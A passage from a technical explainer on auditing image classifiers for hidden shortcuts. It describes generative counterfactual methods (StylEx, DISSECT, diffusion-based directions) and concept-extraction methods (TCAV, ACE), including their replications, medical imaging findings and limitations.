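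When the StylEx team trained a generator on retinal photographs without using the classifier, the images it produced all fell into the "healthy" class, so searching that generator's coordinates could not have revealed how the classifier recognises disease.

However, the classifier loss compares outputs, and different features can produce the same output. In one version of the bird detector, either a beak or water is enough. If the generator reconstructed a heron in a pond without the water, this detector's logit would stay at 3 and the classifier loss would stay at zero. The pixel loss would probably prevent such a large omission, but it does little to preserve small details. A redundant feature can therefore be missing from StyleSpace before the search for features begins.

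### The AttFind search

StylEx looks for the coordinates that matter with a procedure called AttFind. To find what pushes the classifier towards a class y, such as "dog", it starts with a set of images that the classifier assigns to some other class. It then repeats the following steps:

1. For every remaining image and every style coordinate not yet listed, it generates one version with the coordinate increased and one with it decreased, and records the change in the logit for y.
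2. It averages the changes for each coordinate and direction over the remaining images, and discards any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
3. It adds the coordinate and direction with the largest average to the list.
4. It removes every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold t when that coordinate changed, treating those images as explained.

The search ends when no images remain or the list reaches a chosen length. AttFind then does the same for the next class.

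This invented example has four images, three coordinates and a threshold of 1. Each number is the logit change from moving a coordinate in its better direction.

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average, first round | Average, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | already listed |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 2 |

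AttFind picks A and drops images 1 and 2. On the remaining two images, C has the largest average, so AttFind picks C, drops both images and stops. It never lists B, although B changes two of the logits by 2.5 and has a larger average effect than C over the full set.

The result is a covering set, meaning that for every image, the list contains at least one coordinate with a large effect. This makes the explanation short and varied but incomplete.

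This can make AttFind miss a cue that the bird detector uses. Suppose the auditor runs the search for "bird" on photographs with neither a beak nor water. In both versions of the detector, adding either cue raises every logit by the same large amount, so AttFind lists one cue, drops all the photographs and stops. The search for "no bird" can find the other cue, but only if the auditor's set includes photographs that the detector labels "bird" because of that cue alone.

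Discarding coordinates that raise the logit in both directions can also miss features the classifier relies on. The StylEx paper treats such coordinates as inconsistent, and some of them do only make the image less realistic. But a classifier might label a leaf as sick if it is either paler or darker than normal. Making a healthy leaf paler or darker would then raise the logit for "sick", so AttFind would discard leaf colour.

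For a single photograph, StylEx offers two simpler searches. "Independent" selection tries each listed attribute separately and shows those with the largest effects on that photograph, which may differ from the attributes that matter most on average. "Subset" selection adds one change at a time, choosing the one that shifts the classifier's output most toward a different decision given the changes already made, until the decision flips. In one example, three changes to an image of a diseased leaf each had a small effect but together made the classifier classify the leaf as healthy.

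### How many decisions the attributes could flip

The StylEx team tested classifiers of faces, animals, leaves and retinal photographs, all with at least 95% accuracy. For 1,000 random images per classifier, they measured how often changing up to ten of the top attributes flipped the decision.

"Explaining in Style" compared three approaches: the method of Wu and colleagues, which picks the coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the classes; AttFind applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2; and the full StylEx, with the generator trained on the classifier.

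| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind, ordinary generator | Wu and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing Wu and colleagues' search, which selects coordinates correlated with the classes, with AttFind, which selects coordinates that change the classifier's output. Training the generator on the classifier adds less than one percentage point, presumably because an ordinary face generator already has to represent beards, glasses and white hair to produce convincing faces.

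The training matters far more for images of leaves and retinas, where disease shows up in small, local details that an ordinary generator can omit. The retinal classifier detects a swelling called diabetic macular oedema, and its top attributes included fatty deposits and bleeding, both recognised signs of disease.

Cats and dogs were the hardest case because they differ in so many ways. Changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the decisions, and it took 40 to flip 94%. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the listed attributes are sufficient to flip the decisions, not that the list is complete. In the small example above, changing A and C could flip every decision while B remained unlisted.

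### Whether people could recognise the attributes

A style coordinate has no name, so an auditor has to work out what it changes by looking at the altered images. The StylEx team tested whether people could do this with the top six attributes for each of four classifiers.

In one test, participants saw two animations of the same attribute changing on different images, then chose which of two further animations showed the same change. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx's attributes, participants were right 98% of the time for perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. With the attributes from Wu and colleagues' method, accuracy ranged from 65% for cats and dogs to 91% for leaves. That method's leaf attributes were almost as easy to recognise as StylEx's but flipped only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions, so an attribute can be easy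 to recognise even if it has little effect on the classifier.

In the other test, a different group described each change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, the descriptions all had a word in common. Sharing a word is fairly loose agreement, though. In one example from the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, all six people mentioned glasses, but one wrote "bigger glasses" and another "eyeglasses become narrow". The auditor would know to examine the glasses but would still have to find out whether the classifier was responding to their size, shape or presence.

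### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Reproducing StylEx was difficult because Google had released only one trained model and none of the training code. *[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the system in different software and loaded the released weights for the perceived-age classifier. AttFind returned the same top four attributes as the original: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair.

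They also repeated the user tests with 30 people in each. Participants matched the animations correctly 94% of the time for perceived gender and 98% for perceived age, close to the original figures. In the description test, they had the most trouble with skin colour, for which 37% used the word "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light". This is awkward for an auditor, because AttFind ranked skin pigmentation first for the age classifier.

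Van de Geijn and colleagues had less success training a new generator. Even on tiny images of handwritten 8s and 9s, training took about nine hours on one graphics processor. In some runs, the generator never learned to reconstruct the digits. In one run where it did, the classifier predicted "8" for every image, so it gave the generator no useful guidance. The researchers ran out of time to compare training with and without the classifier, so their replication supports AttFind and the user tests but doesn't check the largest differences in the flip-rate table.

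Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) published a separate replication under the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They trained their own models on three datasets at reduced resolution and recruited 54 people for a user study. The attributes they found were distinct and flipped the classifier's decisions, and people could identify them "to a certain degree". They cautioned against comparing their figures directly with the originals because their images were smaller and of poorer quality.

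The generated images also became less realistic as more attributes changed. This affects the cats and dogs, where most flips required more than ten changes. The less an image resembles the training data, the less the classifier's response to it reveals about decisions on ordinary photographs.

### What StylEx found in medical images

Some of StylEx's original developers and a group of medical and social scientists made the most substantial use of it in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023). They applied it to eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Doctors can do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but do not train for others, such as predicting low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye.

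The team changed the search so that it doesn't remove an image after one coordinate has explained it, which matters for completeness. For each classifier, they increased and decreased every eligible coordinate by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, then counted how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. They kept a coordinate if this happened on roughly 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one, and the direction of its effect was consistent. Counting affected images this way would keep B in the small example, because B has a large effect on half of the images.

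A panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists then examined the results. The table gives some of the changes that raised a prediction.

| Prediction | Change that raised it | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | opaque spokes spreading across the lens | a known sign |
| Smoker | wider retinal veins | a known association |
| Low haemoglobin | thicker, denser eyeliner | make-up is more common among women, who are also more likely to have low haemoglobin |
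| High long-term blood sugar | paler edges of the eyelids | possibly a subtle sign of gland disease, which is more common in people with diabetes |
| High long-term blood sugar | a thinner pale ring around the cornea | the sickest patients had left the screening programme, so the older patients who remained were healthier |
| Black patient, from a chest X-ray | lower collarbones | possibly the patient's position during the X-ray |

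The eyeliner result is what an auditor would hope to get from this kind of method. Few people would have listed eyeliner as a candidate feature for a blood test, and a heatmap highlighting the eyelid would have left several other explanations open. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex and found that adding eyeliner raised its prediction that the patient was female. This supports the panel's view that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex.

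Several interpretations depended on knowing how hospitals had collected the images. The pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, so the doctors expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction. Researchers who knew the dataset pointed out that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere.

The collarbones have a similar explanation. They appear higher when a technician takes the X-ray from the front, usually with the patient in bed. In this dataset, such X-rays made up 76% of the images from White patients and 69% of the images from Black patients. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in an article summarising the study, note that this difference matches the direction of the classifier's response, which makes patient position a plausible explanation. Training separate classifiers for the two kinds of X-ray would be a stronger test.

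The search found several signs that doctors already knew, which is reassuring, but nobody knew the full set of features these classifiers relied on. The study therefore cannot show what proportion StylEx found. It also left out candidates at several points:

- The team excluded 2,048 of the 5,952 style coordinates from the start. These belonged to the generator's first two layers, where changes tended to be coarse and unrealistic, but a classifier may well rely on something coarse, such as how the patient is positioned.
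- They adjusted the 10% cut-off by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten attributes. The length of the list therefore reflects what a panel could handle as well as what the classifier used.
- Across the eight tasks, 42 attributes passed the automatic filter, and the panel examined 15 of them in detail. One expert in each field made the selection, favouring changes that were clear, realistic and not repetitive.

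That last step is better suited to a search for new medical knowledge than to an audit. Physiological plausibility counted as a sign of realism, but shortcuts often aren't physiologically plausible. The experts also saw changes that they could not describe or explain.

The team also wanted classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but four of the eight fell below 0.8. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The blood-sugar and smoking classifiers had AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.71. StylEx can still show what such a classifier responds to, but this is weaker evidence about the disease itself. Partly for this reason, Lang and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses, and they stress that the method does not establish causes.

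### What has replaced StylEx

Training is the main practical obstacle. Each generator in the medical study took eight days to train on four of Google's TPUv3 chips, and each new classifier needs its own generator. StyleGAN2 also works best when all the images have a similar layout, as chest X-rays do. Lang and colleagues expected it to work less well on photographs of skin conditions, which vary in background, lighting and camera angle. The bird detector's photographs would pose the same problem.

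Some later work also connected a classifier to a generator's latent space. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube trained a linking network that translates activity in one of the classifier's last layers into the latent space of StyleGAN-XL, a later and larger generator. Others replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing random noise in many small steps. *DiffEx* (2025), developed for microscope images of cells, combines an encoder's output with the classifier's prediction, as StylEx does, but learns directions in the combined space that are meant to be distinct from one another. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues used diffusion to produce counterfactuals for retinal images. DISSECT, another successor, trains a generator to produce several distinct counterfactuals at once.

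A different method, also called DiffEx, requires no training. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) show sample images to a vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, and have it list attributes from general to specific. For faces, "beard" might lead to "goatee". A ready-made diffusion editor then adds each attribute to a set of photographs, and the method ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier. The attributes have names, and the photographs can show whole scenes, such as buildings or outfits.

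To save time, the method tests general groups first and explores only the highest-scoring ones. It keeps a specific attribute only if that attribute scores higher than its group. If "background" has little effect on the bird detector, the method never tests "water".

Kazimi and colleagues report that their method finds a wider range of attributes than StylEx, including holes in the centre of the retina and the colour of leaf veins. However, their leaf and retinal classifiers differed in design from those in the StylEx paper, which may explain some of the difference. A longer list of attributes is also not necessarily more complete.

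The two approaches probably miss different features. StylEx can find features nobody thought of beforehand, such as the eyeliner, but only if its generator has learned to represent them. A method that starts from a written list can test any attribute that the language model lists and the editor can draw.

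## Producing several distinct counterfactuals at once

StylEx tests thousands of coordinates separately and gives the auditor a ranked list. Another approach trains a generator to return several counterfactuals for the same photograph, each changing the decision by altering a different feature. Given a photograph of an empty lawn, a generator that explains the bird detector would ideally return one version with a beak and another with a pond.

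A generator with two outputs tends to produce the same counterfactual twice, because training requires only that each image look realistic and change the decision. If adding a beak is the easiest way to meet these requirements, both outputs will add one, and the auditor won't discover that the classifier also relies on the pond.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) checks for a related fault, "explanation collapse", in which different photographs get nearly the same explanation. An auditor should expect some repetition across photographs, since a detector that relies on beaks will rely on them in many photographs. Repetition within one photograph is more harmful because it hides alternative explanations.

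### One path across the decision boundary

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a generator that turns a photograph into a series of images in which the classifier's probability rises or falls in equal steps. For a smile classifier, the mouth might gradually widen until the decision changes from "not smiling" to "smiling".

The method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins, for example ten. An encoder E converts the photograph x into latent coordinates, and the generator G combines these with the number c of the bin in which the new image should fall:

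x′ = G(E(x), c).

Training enforces three conditions. The images must look real to a discriminator. The classifier's output on x′ must match the requested bin. The generator must return the original photograph when asked to make no change or to reverse an earlier one. Training uses both the classifier's output and its gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects that output. A company that offers its classifier only through a website does not normally reveal the gradient.

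On chest X-rays, raising the requested probability of an enlarged heart made the heart in the image larger, as it should. But the method finds only one path per image, so all the features it reveals must share that path. To test the method on a biased classifier, Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male. When they asked for a "not smiling" face, 35% of the generated faces also changed gender, according to a separate gender classifier, compared with 12% when they asked for a "smiling" face. For a classifier trained on balanced data, the figures were 8% and 7%.

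The bias was therefore measurable but hard to see. Online workers looked at series generated for the biased classifier and judged whether only the smile was changing or both smile and gender. The majority chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the images. The difference was much clearer beside the series for the unbiased classifier, but an auditor would not normally have such a classifier.

The generator also lost fine detail. In X-rays, it kept the size and shape of the lungs but had trouble reproducing the breasts and collarbones, so it would have been a poor tool for finding the collarbone cue that Lang and colleagues later reported.

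### How DISSECT keeps its counterfactuals apart

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends this design from one path to K paths, called concept traversals. The generator takes the photograph x, the probability α that the classifier should assign to the new image, and a number k that selects one of the K concepts. Each path should change the classifier's decision by changing something different in the image.

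Adding the knobs is not enough to produce distinct counterfactuals. DISSECT tested a modified version of progressive exaggeration with the same K knobs but no penalty for repetition, and its knobs converged on the same change. DISSECT therefore adds another network, the disentangler R, which receives an image before and after a change and predicts which knob produced the difference.

In the table, x̄ is the changed image, G(x, α, k), and x̃ is the result of using the same knob to return x̄ to the original probability, f(x).

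| Loss | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | −[α log f(x̄) + (1 − α) log(1 − f(x̄))] | an output that differs from the requested probability |
| Reconstruction | ‖x − G(x, f(x), k)‖₁, averaged over the knobs | changes to the image when the request is for no change |
| Cycle | ‖x − x̃‖₁, averaged over the knobs | changes that the same knob cannot undo |
| Adversarial | hinge GAN loss | images that the discriminator can tell from real ones |
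| Disentangling | CE(k, R(x, x̄)) + CE(k, R(x̄, x̃)) | changes that R cannot trace to the right knob |

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that R gives to the correct knob. If two knobs both add the same beak, R can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, so each half of the disentangling loss is about 0.69 and the total is about 1.39. If one knob adds a beak and the other a pond, R can give the correct knob a probability of 99%, and the total falls to about 0.02.

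The generator and R minimise the same loss, unlike the generator and discriminator in a GAN, which compete. The generator can lower this loss only by making the results of the knobs easier to tell apart, while the classifier loss ensures that each knob still changes the decision. Nobody has to label the concepts or name them in advance.

The loss requires that R can distinguish the changes, but they can still affect the same feature. For example, one knob could add a yellow beak and another a black one. R could easily distinguish them, but the auditor would still not learn about the pond. The loss also doesn't require the difference to be visible to people.

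### Three tests with planted features

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared DISSECT with the modified version of progressive exaggeration on three classifiers whose important features they had set in advance.

The first classifier accepted computer-drawn scenes of a single object if the object was red or the floor was cyan. Given a scene with neither, one of DISSECT's two knobs made the floor cyan and the other made the object red. The modified baseline's two knobs made the same change as each other.

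This rule is like that of the bird detector, for which either a beak or water is enough. The difficult scenes are therefore those that the classifier already accepts. When the object was red and the floor was not cyan, one knob turned the object orange and the other turned it violet. The images differ, but both knobs changed the same feature, because the decision in these scenes depended only on the object's colour. When the object was red and the floor was cyan, each knob changed both colours. To learn that either colour is enough by itself, the auditor has to look at other scenes.

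The second test used over 2,600 artificial images of skin lesions. A lesion counted as melanoma, a skin cancer, if it was asymmetrical, had jagged borders, contained several colours or was too large to fit in a 40-by-40-pixel square. Surgical markings appeared more often on the melanoma images, as they do in real clinics. With K set to 5, the knobs controlled colour, diameter, asymmetry, border, and a mixture of surgical markings and colour.

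The last knob weakens the claim that DISSECT uncovered the shortcut. Colour is one of the real signs of melanoma in this data, so a knob that changes colour and markings together could change the decision through colour alone. The markings are still a good candidate for the shortcut, but confirming it would require adding and removing them without changing anything else.

For the third test, the team trained a smile classifier on photographs of celebrities. All the smiling faces had blond hair or bangs (a fringe), and all the others had dark hair and no bangs. One of DISSECT's two knobs mainly turned the hair blond, while the other left the hair colour alone and tried to add bangs. The baseline's knobs again produced similar changes. The classifier may also have responded to the mouth, but DISSECT had no third knob to show this.

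The team measured distinctness by training a new network after each test to guess which knob had changed an image. The table gives each network's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of actual changes that it traced to the right knob.

| Test | K | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, DISSECT | Recall, baseline | Recall, DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red object or cyan floor | 2 | 45.3% | 100% | 30.3% | 100% |
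| Skin lesions | 5 | 85.1% | 96.0% | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| Smiling faces | 2 | 18.7% | 95.0% | 15.2% | 96.1% |

Accuracy alone is misleading for the skin lesions. Another generator in the comparison also scored 85.1%, although its recall was zero. Presumably, accuracy includes correctly identifying unused knobs, which are most of the five. Recall improved much more, from almost nothing to about three quarters with DISSECT, but about a quarter of DISSECT's changes were still hard to attribute.

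### Five measures of quality

Distinctness is one of five measures in the paper. The results for the smiling faces show why it was needed.

| Measure | How the team calculated it | Baseline | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | correlation between the requested probability and the classifier's output | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Realism | FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images (lower is better) | 13.3 | 11.1 |
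| Distinctness | accuracy of a new network in guessing which knob changed the image | 18.7% | 95.0% |
| Substitutability | accuracy on real photographs of a classifier trained only on generated ones | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Stability | difference between the counterfactuals for a photograph and for noisy copies of it (lower is better) | 0.446 | 0.567 |

On importance, substitutability and stability, the baseline did about as well as DISSECT or slightly better. Without a measure of distinctness, a generator that showed the auditor the same thing twice would have scored well.

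Distinctness alone isn't enough, either. In the coloured scenes, one generator scored 100% for distinctness, but its images hardly affected the classifier's decisions. Giving too much weight to DISSECT's disentangling loss produces a similar result. On the faces, the knobs could be told apart with 18.7% accuracy without that loss, 82.3% at a weight of 0.1, and 96.0% at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, accuracy was still 96.0%, but the knobs no longer explained the classifier's decisions, because the correlation between requested and actual probability fell to 0.04. Another network could also tell the generated faces from real ones 98% of the time.

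None of the five measures accounts for features that DISSECT missed. If the smile classifier had also relied on a third feature, such as glasses, DISSECT's two knobs could have had the same scores without revealing it. The evidence that DISSECT found every feature comes from the planted features, and the researchers set K with those features in mind: two for the two colours, two for blond hair and bangs, and five for the four signs of melanoma and the markings.

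An auditor doesn't know the right value of K. If it is too small, some features will be missed or combined into one concept. If it is too large, the disentangling loss will push the generator to split one feature into several versions, such as a yellow beak and a black beak. Trying another value requires retraining the generator. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that their method may not find all of a classifier's biases, and that some of the concepts it finds may mean nothing to people. They had not yet tested whether people could recognise the concepts.

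### Directions that work on a whole dataset

DISSECT and StylEx must both train a new generator for each classifier, using the classifier's gradient. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) instead searches the latent space of an existing generator and needs only the classifier's scores on the images submitted to it.

Their generator is a diffusion autoencoder. It represents an image by a short code, z, typically of 512 numbers, and a much larger noise map. The code holds the main content of the image, and the noise map holds small details such as the position of individual hairs. The method keeps the noise map fixed and looks for a direction d in which to move the code. A good direction lowers the loss

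L = f(x̃) + λ · s(x, x̃),

where x̃ is the changed image, f is the classifier's score for the original class, s is LPIPS, the measure of perceptual difference that StylEx also uses, and λ sets the balance between them. The search starts from a single source photograph:

1. Encode the photograph, make thousands of small random changes to its code, and generate an image from each.
2. Record the classifier's score for each image and its LPIPS distance from the photograph.
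3. Train a small proxy network to predict those two numbers from the code.
4. Calculate directions from the proxy, whose gradient is available even though the classifier's is not.
5. To explain any other photograph, move its code along one of these directions, try 128 step lengths, and keep the image with the lowest loss.

The g-direction comes from the proxy's gradient, which gives the direction in which the predicted loss changes fastest. The h-directions supply alternatives to this single direction. They come from the proxy's second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves around the source photograph. They are at right angles to one another, and the method ranks them by how strongly the loss curves along each one.

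A direction calculated from one image also changes the classifier's decision on most other images. A single g-direction changed 96.0% to 97.5% of decisions about age and smiling on two collections of celebrity faces. On chest X-rays, the rate was about 90% for three of the five findings tested, 78.3% for partial lung collapse and 74.7% for lung lesions. The h-directions varied more. For smiles in the higher-resolution collection, the best three changed 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of decisions. For partial lung collapse, one h-direction changed 99.2%, compared with the g-direction's 78.3%.

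The searches take fairly little compute. In most settings, the loss stopped improving after about 8,000 generated images. But they also require an autoencoder. Sobieski and Biecek used a ready-made one for the higher-resolution faces but trained their own for the other faces and for the X-rays.

### When one direction changes several things

A direction can change nearly every decision without representing a single feature that the classifier relies on everywhere. The g-direction for age, for example, altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek found it hard to name an attribute that the direction changed in every photograph. For the bird detector, such a direction might add a beak to a lawnmower and water to an empty lawn.

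The choice of source photograph matters too. Directions from five different photographs changed nearly the same share of decisions about age, 96.4% on average with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But they altered the same face in visibly different ways, especially around the eyes and chin, so each pointed to a different explanation of the classifier's decisions. An auditor who found only one direction would have had no reason to look for another based on the share of decisions it changed.

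Sobieski and Biecek suggest using several source photographs or the h-directions to get more variety. They measured variety by the LPIPS distance between counterfactuals of the same face, which was about 0.32 among the h-directions for both age and smiling in the higher-resolution collection. LPIPS measures how different two images look, so it has the same weakness as DISSECT's guessing network. In the smile example, all the h-directions changed the cheeks and mouth in different ways. Directions at right angles in the latent space need not correspond to separate features.

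The way the generator learned its latent space may be partly responsible. According to *LeapFactual* (2025), a generator trained without class information mixes class-related features with all the others. Moving the latent code to change the class then tends to change unrelated features too.

The quality of the images also limits what the method can find. With two other generators, the g-direction changed fewer decisions about age, only 76% with StyleGAN-XL and 71% with ALAE. Sobieski and Biecek attribute this to the generators being worse at producing and reconstructing images. For the X-rays, the quarter of lung-lesion decisions that did not change may depend on details that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, although the study does not establish this.

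A high flip rate can also be suspicious. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained only on celebrity faces changed 91% of an ImageNet classifier's decisions from "military uniform" to "pajama". The researchers took this as evidence that the method works on unfamiliar images. But an autoencoder trained on faces had little chance to learn what pyjamas look like, and the experiment did not test whether people could recognise the changes. An auditor should look at the images before counting such a direction as a feature.

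### Clustering the images before looking for directions

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) also uses a diffusion autoencoder but gets its directions from groups of similar images. It encodes the images of one class and divides the codes into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It then trains a linear classifier to recognise each group, and the classifier's weights give the direction towards that group. Moving the code of an image from outside the class along each direction produces one counterfactual per group.

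Changing the number of groups only requires clustering again, whereas DISSECT has to retrain its generator. The method needs class labels but no labels for individual features.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues gave photographs of people with blond hair and people with bangs the same label, then checked whether DifCluE could tell the two groups apart. They started from faces with neither attribute, generated two counterfactuals for each, and used a separate network to check whether the expected attributes had appeared. They repeated this with three other pairs, including "young" with "smiling" and "attractive" with "eyeglasses". For those three pairs, the expected attribute appeared in 73% to 87% of DifCluE's images and 48% to 65% of DISSECT's. Jain and colleagues summarise the results as 83% for DifCluE and 53% for DISSECT.

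DISSECT scored higher on distinctness, however, with an accuracy of 0.95 compared with 0.93 for DifCluE. Two methods can thus be almost equally good at producing distinct counterfactuals but differ greatly in how often those counterfactuals show the planted attributes. The comparison is rough because DISSECT's figures for distinctness, substitutability and importance match those in the 2021 paper, where it explained a biased smile classifier. The network that checked for the attributes also made mistakes, and its detections of blond hair were correct about 80% of the time.

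The bigger problem for an auditor is that the procedure, as described, chooses its directions without using the classifier, so the groups reflect how the images vary. Clustering bird photographs might separate birds in flight from birds on branches, a difference that may have no effect on the detector's output. Recovering two attributes from a merged label shows that the method can find subgroups in data, but not that it can find the features a trained classifier uses. As with Boruta, the auditor would still have to run the classifier on the results.

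### Mapping which features move together

A method can also record mixed changes instead of trying to eliminate them. *GLANCE: Global to Local Architecture-Neutral Concept-based Explanations* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) builds a graph whose arrows show which latent features change when another one does. It is unrelated to the GLANCE that chooses actions for refused applicants.

This method requires much more access than Sobieski and Biecek's. It takes the classifier's internal representation of each image just before the final layer and trains a version of StyleGAN2 to rebuild the image from that representation. During training, it aligns some latent features with "context" features that people have labelled, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. It also encourages the remaining features, which have no names, to be independent of one another.

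To build the graph, the method raises or lowers one latent feature by 1, generates the image, and passes it back through the classifier and encoder. If another feature has changed by more than a set proportion, the method adds an arrow from the first feature to the other. A further test removes indirect links. Suppose changing feature A changes both B and C. The method sets B directly to the value it took when A changed. If C then reaches nearly the same value as it did when A changed, the method keeps the arrow from B to C and drops the one from A to C.

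The arrows help an auditor spot edits that change more than one feature. If a "smile" edit also changes the apparent age, either change could have shifted the classifier's output. But the arrows only describe how features change together in the generated images, not whether a decision requires both features, can result from either one, or doesn't depend on one of them. The method estimates each feature's effect on a decision separately.

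Kori and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on a classifier that predicts gender from faces. Across 1,000 explanations, it scored 0.97 for faithfulness, compared with 0.92 for the best of four established methods that highlight parts of an image. Faithfulness measures how much information the explanations share with the latent features that the method took from the classifier. It does not measure whether changing a feature changes the decision, so a high score is weak evidence that the classifier relies on that feature.

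For the faces, the graph covered ten attributes that Kori and colleagues chose from a list of forty, partly by judging which were independent. They left interpreting the other latent features to future work. An unlabelled shortcut might therefore be present in the model of the classifier but appear to the auditor only as a numbered coordinate.

### Checking each direction against the classifier

The most recent of these methods tests many separate directions and keeps those that change decisions. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start with a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of images. They add a "dictionary" of directions in its internal representation and a diffusion model that turns an edited representation back into an image. Each edit moves the image along one direction and stays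 within the range seen in real data.

Bender and colleagues contrast this with methods that give each classifier a single direction, along which hair colour, make-up and gender may change together. They include Global Counterfactual Directions in that group. The description fits its g-direction but leaves out its h-directions. Their benchmark used a plain diffusion autoencoder to represent the whole group, so it does not measure how well the h-directions work.

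To rank the dictionary for a particular classifier, the method first fits a linear approximation of the classifier in the foundation model's representation. It then generates the edited images and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts as a "verified flip" only if it changes the real classifier's decision and the new image demonstrably differs along the intended direction. The second condition guards against edits that change the decision through some other property.

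One demonstration used a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars, and an already public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The direction most active in the photographs was "trains", which doesn't help tell the two classes apart. Ranking directions by verified flips instead put changes to the body of the car first, followed by rail tracks, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. Retraining the classifier to rely less on the tracks raised its average accuracy across groups with and without them from 96.4% to 97.2%.

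The before-and-after images also showed that some of the dictionary's automatic labels were misleading. The direction labelled "bin" changed the body of the car, and the one labelled "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture. An auditor who read only the labels would have dismissed "bin", which was a proper feature, and misunderstood the "tracks" shortcut.

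For everyday photographs, this ranking requires only the linear approximation, not a new generator or dictionary. In other fields, such as medical imaging, someone may have to train both. The ranking depends on which directions the dictionary contains and which images the generator can produce. Because each edit follows one direction, the ranking can miss redundant cues, such as a heron's beak and the pond water around it, unless the auditor includes photographs that contain only one of the cues or neither.

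## Extracting concepts from the classifier's own activations

Methods that rely on a generator can miss any feature the generator cannot produce. The alternative is to examine the classifier's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to a decision. If the bird detector responds to water, photographs containing water should shift its activations in a similar direction. A concept is a recognisable property that corresponds to such a direction, or to a single unit of the network.

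An auditor first collects activations from many images or parts of images and decomposes them into a manageable number of concepts. The auditor then measures how much each concept affects the output, and finally names each one by looking at the images in which it is strongest. This requires access to the network's internals, but not training a generator.

### From chosen concepts to discovered ones

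TCAV, the method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, starts with a concept that a person has chosen. To test "striped", the auditor collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction at right angles to the boundary between the two sets is the concept vector, v. For an image with activations a, the sensitivity of the logit h to the concept is

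S = ∇h(a) · v,

which is how fast the logit rises as the activations move slightly towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some vector, so the procedure repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accepts the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

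The score does not depend on the size of S, so a concept that raises every logit by a negligible amount scores 1.0. This may be why TCAV gave colour the highest possible score in the test with coloured bars, even though the network did not use colour. TCAV also cannot find a concept that nobody has thought to test.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that automates the choice of concepts. It takes 50 photographs of one class, cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, and runs every segment through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters and gives each cluster a TCAV score. When the researchers applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in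 48.

ACE found the jerseys without anyone suggesting them, which is the advantage of automatic discovery. But it discards small clusters whose segments come from few photographs, to avoid listing incidental background. It would normally discard a watermark that appears on 5 of the 50 photographs before measuring its effect on the classifier.

### Three ways to decompose activations

Clustering is one of several decompositions that solve the same problem under different restrictions, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Let A be a table of activations with one row per image part and one column per unit. The aim is to find a matrix V, whose columns are the concept directions, and a matrix U, whose rows give the amount of each concept in each image part, that minimise

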